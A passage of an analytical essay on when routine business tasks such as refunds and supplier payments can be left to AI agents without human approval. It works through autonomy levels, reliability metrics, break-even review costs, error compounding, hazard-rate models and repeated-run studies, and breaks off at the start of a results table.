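# How much autonomy to give AI agents over the next five to ten years, and the evidence on full autonomy in routine business tasks

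## What full autonomy means and how reliable an agent must be to deserve it

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that uses software tools to take several steps toward a goal that a person sets. A chatbot can answer a question about an invoice, but an agent can also open the email containing the invoice, look up the order, post the entry to the ledger and schedule the payment. Some forecasters expect that within five to ten years, between 2031 and 2036, it will be reasonable to let agents do such routine business tasks without a person approving their actions. Whether they are right depends on how reliable agents become and on what "reasonable" requires, which is less obvious than it seems.

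The word "agent" has no settled meaning. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, point out that even the leading developers stress different properties. OpenAI writes of "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition depends on a language model directing its own process and use of tools. OpenAI's wording includes independence in the definition of an agent, which would partly settle by definition how much autonomy agents should have. In the broader sense adopted above, a system that asks a clerk before every payment is still an agent.

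### Routine tasks and full autonomy

Routine business tasks are office work that recurs often, follows a known procedure and has an outcome that someone can check. In an accounts office, examples include matching supplier invoices against purchase orders and delivery notes, issuing customer refunds under a written returns policy, and paying suppliers, where using the wrong bank account may send the money to a thief. Negotiating with a supplier over a disputed delivery isn't routine in this sense, because no procedure settles it and two competent managers might grade the result differently.

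An agent has full autonomy over a task when its actions take effect without a person approving them. Staff see at most logs, samples or totals afterwards. With supplier payments, for example, the money leaves the account before anyone checks the payment.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) divides the range between ordinary software and full autonomy into five levels, according to the user's remaining role. The last column of the table places the accounts office on this scale.

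| Level | User's role | What the user does | In the accounts office |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and runs the work, calling on the agent for help | A clerk matches invoices and has the agent find the purchase order |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares planning and work with the agent, and can take over at any time | The agent matches standard invoices while the clerk handles the odd ones |
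| 3 | Consultant | Gives direction and feedback while the agent leads | The agent works through refund requests and asks how to read the policy on late returns |
| 4 | Approver | Steps in only for blockers, credentials and consequential actions | The agent prepares the payment run; the clerk signs off large sums and new bank accounts |
| 5 | Observer | Reads activity logs and holds an emergency off-switch | The agent matches, refunds and pays; the clerk reads the log |

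At level 4 the agent already sends small payments without anyone seeing them, so an office can allow full autonomy for one class of payment and require sign-off for another within the same system. Level 5 is stricter than full autonomy needs to be. Under Feng and colleagues' definition, the observer can switch the agent off but cannot otherwise give input or change its course. An office that checks a sample of refunds on Friday and rewrites the agent's instructions on Monday therefore falls outside level 5, even though nobody approved any of the refunds.

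Feng and colleagues' central claim is that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from what the agent is able to do. They illustrate this with an imaginary agent that has the same model, tools and computer at all five levels and differs only in when it stops for the user. They write for developers, but a firm that deploys an agent makes the same kind of choice when it sets the amount above which a payment needs a signature. Raising that amount from $0 to $10,000 doesn't make the agent more capable. A firm can require a very capable agent to always ask, or let a fairly weak one run unattended if its task is narrow enough. Forecasts of what agents will be able to do therefore don't establish what firms should let them do alone.

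Feng and colleagues think the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases, since simple errors can compound over many steps with nobody there to intervene. They allow an exception for closed environments, where the consequences cannot reach the outside world. The final version of *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* spells out another, for information so complex that a person who intervened would add errors. An accounts office fits the first exception badly, because its job is to pay people outside the office. Whether it fits the second depends on how good the clerks are at checking.

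To place an agent on the scale, they propose running it on test tasks and gradually adding user help until its accuracy exceeds a threshold *T*. An agent that exceeds *T* with no help counts as level 5. They don't specify *T*, and most of the difficulty is in choosing it.

### Four ways to measure success

The simplest measure of reliability is the success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent completes the task correctly. If an agent attempts 100 refunds and gets 90 right, its success rate is 90%. Testers usually run each task several times because a model's output varies between runs, as Anthropic explains in its guidance on evaluating agents.

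Two other measures make use of those repeats. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds; *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gives the standard way to estimate it. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a set of simulated customer-service jobs that includes returns and refunds, added pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts succeed. For a task on which each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*,

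pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^k and pass^k = *p*^k.

With *p* = 0.9 and *k* = 8, pass@k (the chance that at least one attempt succeeds) is above 99.99%, and pass^k (the chance that all of them succeed) is 43%. Pass@k suits a programmer who can test eight drafts and keep one that works. But a refund goes out only once, whether or not it is right, so pass^k is the better measure for office work.

Benchmarks average these figures over many tasks, which can hide differences between them. Suppose an agent always gets ordinary refunds right but succeeds only 80% of the time on refunds of orders paid partly by gift card, and the test contains equal numbers of both. Its success rate is still 90%, but its average pass^8 is 58%, well above the 43% for an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every refund. The errors also all fall on one recognisable kind of refund, which the office can send to a clerk. Reliability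 in the wider sense means knowing where failure is likely, as well as giving the same result on repeated runs, staying stable under small changes to the input and limiting the harm when things go wrong.

An agent's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, but its success rate can vary widely between those tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of an agent running GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third,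 always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The time horizon is easy to misapply to routine work. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and by the same reasoning a month of invoices is a task of a few minutes done many times. The difficulty is getting nearly every invoice right. METR (2026) warns that people cannot necessarily delegate every task shorter than an agent's 50% horizon, because some tasks, where reliability is critical and errors are hard to spot, need success rates of 98% or more before automation is worthwhile. METR publishes no 99% horizon, which would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of length, with far fewer than one in a hundred of them faulty.

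None of the four measures sets the threshold *T*. An office that issues 1,000 refunds a week can accept some wrong ones as long as they cost less than checking would.

### The break-even error rate

Suppose an agent gets a share *e* of its tasks wrong. Reviewing a task costs *c*, the reviewer catches a share *d* of the errors, and each error that nobody catches costs *L*. Without review, errors cost *eL* per task on average. With review, the firm pays *c* and still bears the errors that slip through, for a total of *c* + (1 − *d*)*eL*. Dropping review is cheaper when

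*eL* < *c* + (1 − *d*)*eL*, which reduces to *e* < *c*/(*dL*).

The right-hand side is the break-even error rate. (The derivation ignores the cost of correcting an error once a reviewer has caught it. If correction costs *R*, then *L* − *R* takes the place of *L*.)

Suppose a review costs $3 and catches 70% of errors. If a wrong refund costs $60, the break-even error rate is 3/(0.7 × 60), or about 7%. At an error rate of 5%, a thousand unreviewed refunds produce $3,000 of losses. Reviewing them all costs $3,000 in clerks' time and still leaves $900 of losses, so the office is better off without review. If the error is instead a payment to the wrong supplier account, which costs $5,000, the break-even rate drops to 3/(0.7 × 5,000), about 0.09%, or one error in roughly 1,170 payments. An agent that errs 1% of the time is therefore reliable enough to handle the refunds without review, but its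 error rate is nearly twelve times the break-even rate for the payments.

Long before AI, the quality-control statistician W. Edwards Deming gave manufacturers the same rule for incoming parts. They should inspect every part if the defective share is above the ratio of inspection cost to repair cost, and none if it is below. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) repeats his example of a department store's office, where inspecting a transaction costs $0.25 and correcting a mistake later costs $500. The break-even error rate is therefore 0.05%. The actual rate was 0.1%, so the store should inspect every transaction. Deming's rule assumes that inspection catches every defect. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) drops that assumption and derives a rule for reviewing fields in invoices and similar documents that includes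 the error rate remaining after review. Setting that rate to (1 − *d*)*e* gives the formula above.

In *Better Bill GPT* (2025), a comparison of language models with people who check legal invoices, human review cost $4.17 to $4.47 per invoice and took between three and five and a half minutes, so three dollars seems fair for a simpler invoice. The 70% figure for *d* is a shakier assumption and could well be too high. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites evidence that AI systems make errors at rates, and in patterns, that people miss when they review outputs alone, and Feng and colleagues worry that approvers will drift into rubber-stamping.

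A low *d* makes the case for full autonomy look stronger even though the agent has not improved. If bored clerks catch only 35% of wrong refunds, the break-even error rate doubles to 14%. A company with poor review has a reason to stop paying for it, but fixing the review may be better.

An office can also have people check only some of the work. *MADP* (2026), which describes a document-processing pipeline, reports 98.5% accuracy when people review the 15% of documents that the system flags, compared with 85% for a fully automated baseline. With the $3 review above, the baseline's 15% error rate would be tolerable only where an uncaught error costs less than about $29. *The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that where checking costs far less than producing, as in pulling fields from a document, a tool is worth having even if people check every output. Offices may therefore get most of the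 savings well before agents are fully autonomous.

### What the formula leaves out

*L* is an average, and an average is a poor guide when rare errors cause very large losses. An agent that reads 1,250.00 as 12,500.00, an example from Lonkar, makes a one-character slip that causes a large loss. Suppose one refund error in a thousand costs $50,000 and the others cost $60. The average rises to about $110, and the break-even error rate falls from 7% to under 4%. A trial that turned up 300 errors would still have about a three-in-four chance of including none of the expensive ones, and the office would then keep relying on the 7% figure. A small firm also has to consider whether it could survive a $50,000 loss, which it can't judge from the average.

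Errors may also occur together. If a supplier changes its invoice layout, an agent may misread every invoice from that supplier on the same day. If each error costs the same regardless of the others, clustering doesn't change the average total cost, but 400 wrong payments in one morning can empty an account when 400 spread over a year would not. A second agent is an imperfect safeguard because it may make the same mistake. *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026) tested ten agents on an archive of scanned financial records and found that 62% of the wrong numbers matched an answer from another agent. The agents solved 68 of the tasks in at least one attempt, but a majority vote would have solved at most 50.

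Mistakes can also compound. A wrong bank account that the agent saves today will misdirect next month's payment. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this by making the harm from each unreviewed action rise with the share of actions left unreviewed. In its low-stakes example, where the basic harm per action is a third of the cost of review, the cheapest policy leaves 78% of actions unreviewed, whereas the simple formula would leave all of them unreviewed.

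Deming's rule applies only when the process is in statistical control, meaning that its error rate stays stable, and somebody must keep sampling to check that it does. Papadakis, a quality engineer who applied the rule to manufacturing cases, calls it critical that no batch arrives from a process that has gone out of control. In several of his cases, full inspection had to continue indefinitely because the process never improved enough to end it.

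An office therefore has to know *e*, and misjudging it is harmful. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, had an AI reviewer check financial briefs that another AI had drafted. When Lijo told the reviewer that the drafter erred a tenth as often as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. The experiment involved no people, so it is weak evidence about clerks. But in his model of checking, overestimating an agent's reliability tenfold causes several times as much loss as underestimating it tenfold, which is a general reason for caution. Low error rates also take many trials to prove, and Lonkar calculates that showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a single error.

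The error rate at which a firm can drop review also depends on whose losses *L* includes. The cost of an error that gets through is, in Lijo's words, "paid by someone, often someone else". If the agent refuses a valid refund, the customer may lose $240 in money and time, while the firm loses $60 in goodwill. A firm that counts only its own loss can drop review at any error rate below 7%. If it counts both, the limit is about 1.4%. A firm left to itself will tend to use the smaller *L*.

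Finally, the calculation compares an agent under review with the same agent without review, and leaves out the clerk who does the work today. Including the clerk would strengthen the case for the agent. If clerks send 2% of supplier payments to the wrong account and the agent sends 1%, the unsupervised agent is already an improvement on current practice, even at nearly twelve times the break-even rate. In *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), three human annotators answered 30 questions from financial documents after being given the right pages. Their accuracy on exact answers was about 28% lower than the agents', and they took about four times as long. That is a small sample, and annotators answering test questions lack a clerk's knowledge of the suppliers. The human reviewers in *Better Bill GPT* were also less accurate than the models. Anyone who demands near-perfection from an agent should therefore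 explain why the office has accepted less from its staff.

"Reasonable" therefore has no single threshold. Even in the same accounts office, with the same agent and the same price of review, the tolerable error rate for a $60 mistake is more than 80 times the rate for a $5,000 one, before any allowance for rare disasters or for losses that fall on customers. The thresholds will also change over the decade, and sometimes agents will need to be more accurate to work alone. If better software lets a clerk check a refund for $1.50 instead of $3, the break-even error rate halves to about 3.6%, and an agent with a 5% error rate that was previously good enough to work alone no longer is.

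## How errors add up over long tasks

The break-even error rate applies to a whole task, but an agent can make an error at any step. An agent might take 20 steps to pay a supplier's invoice, including opening the email, reading the amount, finding the purchase order, comparing the two and looking up the bank account. A small chance of error at each step can add up to a large chance of a wrong payment. How fast it adds up depends partly on whether the agent corrects its mistakes and partly on whether some invoices are harder than others.

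### Independent steps

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, regardless of whether it got the other steps right, and a single wrong step ruins the task. The chance that it gets all *n* steps right is then *p*^n.

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 20-step task about 82% of the time and a 100-step task 37% of the time. To complete the 20-step task 99% of the time, it needs a success rate per step of 0.99^(1/20), or about 99.95%, which is one error in 2,000 steps. For the 100-step task, it needs 99.99% per step.

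By the same arithmetic, halving the error rate per step roughly doubles the length of task that an agent can complete. The chance of success falls to one half after ln(0.5)/ln(*p*) steps, where *p* is the accuracy per step. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 138 at 99.5% and 693 at 99.9%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) therefore argues that tests of short tasks can give a false impression that progress is slowing.

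*From Determinism to Delegation* (Alenezi, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is right 95% of the time at each step and so completes only 36% of 20-step tasks. The paper calls *p*^n, where *p* is the accuracy per step and n is the number of steps, an upper bound on the completion rate because real errors are often correlated and can cascade. But correlation tends to raise the completion rate, because for a given average accuracy, errors that cluster in a few tasks leave more tasks free of errors. For example, if an agent averages 95% accuracy per step but all its errors fall in the same 5% of tasks, where it gets every step wrong, it completes 95% of its tasks.

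The formula is too optimistic when someone measures *p* on short tasks and applies it to long ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* found that accuracy per step fell as the number of steps grew, even though the models already had the plan and the knowledge they needed. One reason was that models made more mistakes when their input contained their own earlier mistakes. Larger models had the same problem, but letting a model reason before answering reduced it.

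### Noticing and repairing errors

So far a wrong step has been fatal. Suppose instead that the agent notices and repairs a share *r* of its errors before they do any harm. A step now ruins the task with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*), and the chance of success over *n* steps becomes

[1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)]^n.

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete a 100-step task 37% of the time if it repaired none of its errors, 61% if it repaired half, and 90% if it repaired nine in ten. If it repaired 95% of its errors, it would complete 20-step tasks 99% of the time. Self-checking that repairs 95% of errors therefore improves the success rate as much as a twentyfold cut in the error rate.

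Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, measured how often agents repair their own errors. They examined 1,259 recordings of agents working in browsers, documents and spreadsheets, and identified 1,403 errors. Two language models proposed the labels and three researchers checked every one. On OSWorld, a widely used set of desktop and browser tasks, the agents repaired 54.8% of their errors without help, typically within two steps. On a separate set of web tasks, an agent running GPT-5 repaired 32.8%. The share on OSWorld was 45.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 65.9% for the later Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a gap of about 20 points remained when the two were compared on the same tasks. In the formula above, with 99% success per step and 100 steps, the increase from 45.6% to 65.9% alone would raise overall success from 58% to 71%.

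Small models are much worse at correcting their own errors. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, an open model small enough to run on a single graphics card, repaired about 19% of its wrong steps in simulated customer-service and other tool-using tasks. It corrected all its errors in only 14% of the runs that contained any.

In the recordings that contained errors, agents completed the task 60% of the time when they repaired every error, 18% when they repaired some and 20.6% when they repaired none. Partial repair was no better than no repair, as one would expect if a single remaining error usually causes failure. But under the formula, agents should always succeed when they repair every error and always fail otherwise. Some of the unrepaired errors were evidently harmless, and some runs failed for reasons that the reviewers hadn't marked as errors. Tasks on which agents repair every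 error are probably easier, so the 60% may overstate the benefit of repair.

After an agent had repaired one error, it repaired 76% of later errors of the same type but only 47.5% of other types. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what they learned from the first repair, but some types of error may also be easy to repair every time, including the first.

In an accounts office, an agent that spots a wrong account number while filling in the payment form can correct it. If it spots the error after the bank has sent the money, it can only report the loss. For payments, then, *r* should count only the errors that the agent catches before it submits the form, and the agent may have just a step or two to catch them.

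### The half-life model

Real tasks rarely divide into equal steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, avoids the problem by counting minutes of skilled human work. His model uses the hazard rate, which is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task given no failure so far. If the hazard rate stays constant throughout a task, success declines with length in the way that a radioactive substance decays:

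success rate at length *t* = 0.5^(*t*/*T*₅₀),

where *T*₅₀ is the agent's 50% time horizon. An agent with a half-life of two hours succeeds on 50% of two-hour tasks, 25% of four-hour tasks and 12.5% of six-hour tasks.

The model also gives the horizon at any other success rate *q*. Setting 0.5^(*t*/*T*₅₀) equal to *q* and taking logarithms gives *t*/*T*₅₀ = ln(*q*)/ln(0.5). For 99%, this ratio is 0.0145, so the 99% horizon is about 1/70 of the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh and the 99.9% horizon about 1/700. An agent with a two-hour half-life is therefore 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person less than two minutes.

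Many office tasks are about that short. Suppose a clerk takes three minutes to issue a refund or pay a supplier. An agent with a two-hour half-life would get 98.3% of such tasks right. That is more than enough for the $60 refunds, which have a break-even error rate of 7% and would need a half-life of only 28 minutes. The $5,000 supplier payments have a break-even error rate of about 0.09%, so they would need a half-life of around 40 hours.

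Ord fitted his curve to results from METR's set of 170 tasks, most of them in software. He judged that it matched them about as well as METR's own curve, even though his has one adjustable number and METR's has two. He didn't run a formal test, and he left open whether his model would hold for other kinds of work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord's model predicts a third, but he considered the difference within the margin of error.

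The model fitted the people who attempted METR's tasks less well. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard implies a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but their actual rate was still above 20%. Ord offered two explanations. People may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or the graph may have combined people of different ability, which by itself would make the decline look slower. He added in a footnote that a mixture of easy and hard tasks could distort the agents' curves in the same way, and much of the later dispute is about this possibility.

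### Whether the hazard falls as a task goes on

In January 2026 the researcher Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, the Weibull curve, in which

success rate at length *t* = exp(−(*t*/λ)^k).

The parameter λ sets the overall scale of the hazard, and *k* determines how it changes over the course of a task. The hazard falls if *k* is below 1, stays constant if *k* is 1, as in Ord's model, and rises if *k* is above 1. Hamilton found *k* below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Ord accepted this finding in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and dropped his assumption of a constant hazard.

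For an agent that succeeds on half of all two-hour tasks, a falling hazard means a higher success rate on very long tasks than a constant hazard would give, but a lower one on short tasks. The table compares the two curves.

| Length of task | Success with a constant hazard | Success with a falling hazard (*k* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 98.3% | 92.7% |
| 30 minutes | 84% | 74% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
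| 8 hours | 6% | 20% |

On both curves, half of all attempts fail by the two-hour mark, but more of those failures come early when the hazard falls over time. The 99% horizon therefore shrinks from about 1/69 of the 50% horizon to (1/69)^(1/0.6), or less than 1/1,000. For this agent, that would be about six seconds.

The six-second estimate is too uncertain to rely on. The Weibull curve and METR's log-logistic curve fit the data almost equally well, with METR's slightly ahead, but Ord notes that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long. He concludes that horizons at 99% reliability are "deeply uncertain". An office can't determine whether an agent can pay suppliers on its own by extending either curve to three-minute tasks.

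Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, makes the more basic objection that nobody has measured how the hazard changes between the first and second hour of the same task. METR's short and long tasks are different tasks, so the long ones on which agents succeed may just be the easy ones.

Pooling easy and hard tasks can make the hazard appear to fall even when it is constant for every task. Suppose that half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of eight hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. The pooled success rate is 58% on one-hour tasks, 45% on two-hour tasks, 39% on three-hour tasks and 36% on four-hour tasks. About 42% of attempts seem to fail in the first hour, but only 10% of those that remain seem to fail in the fourth. This happens because nearly all the successes beyond two hours come from easy tasks. A simulation by Zhao with constant hazards and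 varied difficulty produced a fitted *k* of 0.53, a little below the value that Hamilton had found for AI agents.

Zhao proves a general version of this. A curve of the kind METR fits sets a lower limit on the *k* of individual tasks, but no upper limit. So even if the curve seems to show a falling hazard, the hazard within individual tasks could be rising, no matter how much data the curve is based on.

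Repeated runs of the same task can help show how the hazard changes during a run. If the hazard is constant, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed equals the chance that one run of an equally difficult two-hour task succeeds, because both involve two hours at the same hazard. If the hazard rises, the two short runs are safer, because neither reaches the more dangerous second hour. If it falls, they are riskier, because the agent goes through the more dangerous first hour twice. In Zhao's model, a run of length *t* at a task of difficulty *Z* succeeds with probability exp(−*Z*(*t*/*s*)^k), where *s* is a constant. Two such runs both succeed with probability exp(−2*Z*(*t*/*s*)^k), the same as one run of length 2^(1/k) × *t* at the same difficulty. For a one-hour task, that equivalent length is two hours if *k* = 1, about 85 minutes if *k* = 2 and over three hours if *k* =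 0.6.

Zhao applied this test to METR's two public collections of runs, which cover 170 and 228 tasks, 155 of them shared. The 95% interval did not clearly indicate a falling hazard for any model. In the older collection, the intervals for all five frontier models (those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes) indicated a rising hazard. GPT-5, for example, was about as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as once at a 72-minute task. The five results held when Zhao compared only runs that started at different times, which removes some of the agreement that a shared technical fault could cause. Zhao also cites Merlet Echavarría's finding that the 50% horizon is about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter for four successes in a row than for one. A constant hazard would make it four times shorter.

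The results from the newer collection are less clear. Nine of ten frontier models showed a rising hazard in the main analysis, but none did when Zhao kept only the tasks whose length was measured by timing people rather than estimated.

All of this depends on assumptions that can't be verified with METR's data. Runs of a task must be independent once its difficulty is fixed, or at least runs from different batches must be. The mix of easy and hard tasks must be the same at every length, METR's choice of which tasks to rerun mustn't depend on the results in a way that distorts the comparison, and the success curve must be log-logistic. A long task must also behave like a short task that continues for longer. Without that last assumption, the result may only mean that tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people, and Zhao doesn't claim to know which reading is right. To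 find out, someone would have to run agents repeatedly on the same task at several lengths. Zhao also discloses that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and wrote the code, so the reanalysis deserves an independent check. It is more certain that Hamilton's curves don't show agents becoming safer as a task goes on, because this follows from well-established results in statistics.

The length of a task may be a poor guide to its difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how difficult each of METR's 228 tasks was for AI agents. Difficulty rose steadily with the time people needed, except between two and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Many routine office jobs fall in that range. If the same pattern holds for them, knowing how long a job takes a clerk would do little to help predict how often an agent will get it right.

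### A claim that failures accelerate

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, reports direct evidence that agents become more likely to fail at each step as a task goes on. Nine models worked through artificial tasks of up to 32 steps, such as tracking account balances or applying a series of edits to a string of letters. A program checked the answers exactly. Success declined roughly as *p*^n in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In long runs, average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last.

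The conclusion doesn't follow, because errors in these tasks carry forward. If an agent gets one balance wrong, its later balances can be wrong even if it handles every later transaction perfectly. Suppose an agent has a constant 2% chance of a new error at each of 30 steps and never recovers. Its accuracy would average 90% over the first ten steps and 60% over the last ten, even though the chance of a new error stayed the same. To show that this chance rises, Mittal would have to report how often agents fail at each step when they have made no earlier error.

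Mittal's projections for real work are even weaker evidence. He projects 42% success over eight steps and 24% over a hundred from an average accuracy of 61% per step. But compounding 61% gives about 2% over eight steps and practically zero over a hundred. The models he tested were also mostly old or small, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so we can infer little about current agents from their collapse within 16 steps on a simple search task.

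Mittal gave models the same operations with either the full history of the task or a shortened version, and success fell faster with the shortened one. Firms sometimes cut an agent's history to save money, and this result suggests that doing so may make the agent less reliable on long tasks.

### Scattered and concentrated failures

For an office deciding which tasks to leave to an agent, whether the risk of failure rises or falls during a task matters less than the underlying question of whether failures are confined to particular tasks. Two agents could both succeed 80% of the time, but one might always fail the same fifth of tasks and succeed on the rest, while the other has a one in five chance of failing any task.

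| | Fails the same fifth of tasks | Fails any task one time in five |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 80% | 80% |
| Tasks on which all five of five runs succeed | 80% | 33% |
| Tasks on which at least one of five runs succeeds | 80% | 99.97% |
| Tasks on which one of two runs succeeds and the other fails | 0% | 32% |

The first agent resembles the earlier one whose errors all fell on gift-card refunds, and clerks can take over the difficult fifth of its tasks if the office can recognise them. The second agent can fail on any task, so the office can't set aside a difficult group for clerks. But it could have that agent prepare every payment twice and release only those on which the two drafts agree. Both drafts would be wrong on at most 4% of tasks, compared with 20% for a single draft. Comparing drafts won't catch the first agent's errors if it makes the same mistake both times.

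METR's data lie between the two extremes. Nguyen and Fithian found that when one agent attempted the same task several times, the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. That figure would have been about 60% if runs were independent and an agent's chance of success depended only on the length of the task. Even 60% is high, because agents nearly always succeed on the shortest tasks and nearly always fail on the longest. Zhao cites this finding, and the repeated-run test draws on the same excess agreement. Most of the excess probably reflects real differences between tasks, but shared technical faults could account for some of it. Zhao found no clear sign that runs started together agreed more than others, but the test was weak.

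A recent agent shows the pattern more starkly. Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *cua-speedrun*, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra five times on each of 50 OSWorld tasks, at its low reasoning setting. It succeeded in 87.2% of runs, solving 42 tasks every time, two tasks in four of the five runs, and six tasks never. If the failures had been spread randomly across tasks, it would have solved only about 25 tasks all five times. Some of the six unsolved tasks may be faulty and impossible for any agent to pass, which would make the agent look less reliable than it is.

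In other tests, results varied more between runs of the same task. *ORAgentBench* (2026) gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro 107 problems in operations research, the mathematics of planning and allocating resources. In three runs, it solved 47 of them at least once but only 14 every time. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tested agents on aircraft emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit. In 30.6% of the combinations of model and task, the model succeeded in some runs and failed in others. Two models had almost the same success rate, 58.9% and 59.4%, but one succeeded in all three runs on 50.7% of tasks and the other on 42.5%. For ten of the 12 models, more than half of the steps missing from failed runs appeared in another run of the same task, so these agents were often able to do the steps they left out.

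All these tests repeat an identical task, which an accounts office almost never does. Next month's invoice has a different number, date and amount. Even if an agent always fails on one particular invoice, a clerk might not be able to recognise in advance which other invoices it will fail on. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the predictability of failures can vary. It reports tests of agents running Claude Opus 4.6 on 729 tasks on three platforms, for IT support, software development and business administration. An agent limited to a fixed set of tools succeeded on only 16.1% of the IT-support tasks, because many of them needed actions for which it had no tool. An office could list such tasks in advance and keep them for its staff. An agent that wrote its own commands succeeded on 78.7% of all tasks, and between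 76.8% and 80.2% of those on each platform, so knowing the platform would have been almost no help in predicting whether it would fail.

An office would have to try an agent on many examples of each type of task, with the details changed, to find the types it handles dependably. Types on which it never fails would be the natural candidates for full autonomy, but ten successes out of ten are weak evidence, because an agent that errs on one attempt in ten still has a 35% chance of getting ten in a row right. That error rate is too high for the $60 refunds and more than a hundred times too high for the supplier payments.

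## What happens when agents repeat the same task

An agent that gets a refund right today may get the same refund wrong tomorrow, and a single success rate doesn't show how often that happens. For *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University ran agents based on 15 models through the same tasks several times. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail and changed the format of the data. They conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. Their results suggest that this is too pessimistic for structured work such as refunds. But agents are still poor at recognizing which tasks have gone wrong, and an agent working alone needs to do this to pass hard cases to a person.

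### The tasks and the measurements

Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks, GAIA and the airline part of τ-bench. GAIA is a set of questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning, each with one short correct answer. People typically get more than 90% right. The study used 165 of the questions. τ-bench is the simulated customer-service test for which Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k. The agent receives a policy document and tools for looking up and changing bookings, and a second language model plays a customer with a hidden goal. A program then compares the final state of the database with the correct one. Earlier reviewers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the study used only the other 26. These tasks involve changing bookings and issuing refunds under a written policy, which is close to routine business work, while GAIA is more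 like research.

The study tested models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The researchers ran each agent five times on every task. Where a model allowed it, they set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. The remaining differences between runs came from factors such as rounding in the calculations and server load. Agents in normal use often run at a higher temperature and may vary more.

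GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rewrote each instruction five times in the style of a hurried customer, with typos and abbreviations. In other runs, a program injected faults such as timeouts into 20% of tool calls, or renamed data fields and changed formats, such as "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM". After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also checked the transcripts for broken rules.

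Rabanser and colleagues took their four dimensions of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill. They defined twelve measures, all running from 0 to 1. These are the ones that matter most for autonomy:

| Dimension | Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome consistency | (2*p* − 1)², averaged over tasks, where *p* is the share of runs of a task that succeed |
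| Robustness | Robustness to rewording, faults or new formats | Success rate under the change, divided by the normal success rate, with a maximum of 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Of all pairs of one success and one failure, the share in which the success had the higher confidence |
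| Safety | Safety score | 1 minus the chance of a broken rule times its average severity |

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Consistency also includes whether the agent takes similar steps and uses similar resources each time. The predictability part of the score is 1 minus the average squared difference between the agent's confidence and the outcome, which rewards both calibration and discrimination. The researchers left safety out of the average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage in the other 1% would still score highly.

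### Success rates rose faster than consistency

If an agent solves a task in four of five runs, *p* is 0.8 and its outcome consistency on that task is (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. Three successes out of five give 0.04. Five successes and zero successes both give 1, because the measure doesn't depend on whether the repeated result is correct.

The team publishes its scores on a dashboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* from Princeton HAL (Holistic Agent Leaderboard). The table covers three of the 15 models. Its GAIA figures come from HAL's *Benchmark* page, and its τ-bench figures come from the dashboard's pages on *Claude 3 Haiku*, *GPT-5.2* and *GPT-5.5*.

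| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **τ-bench** | | | |
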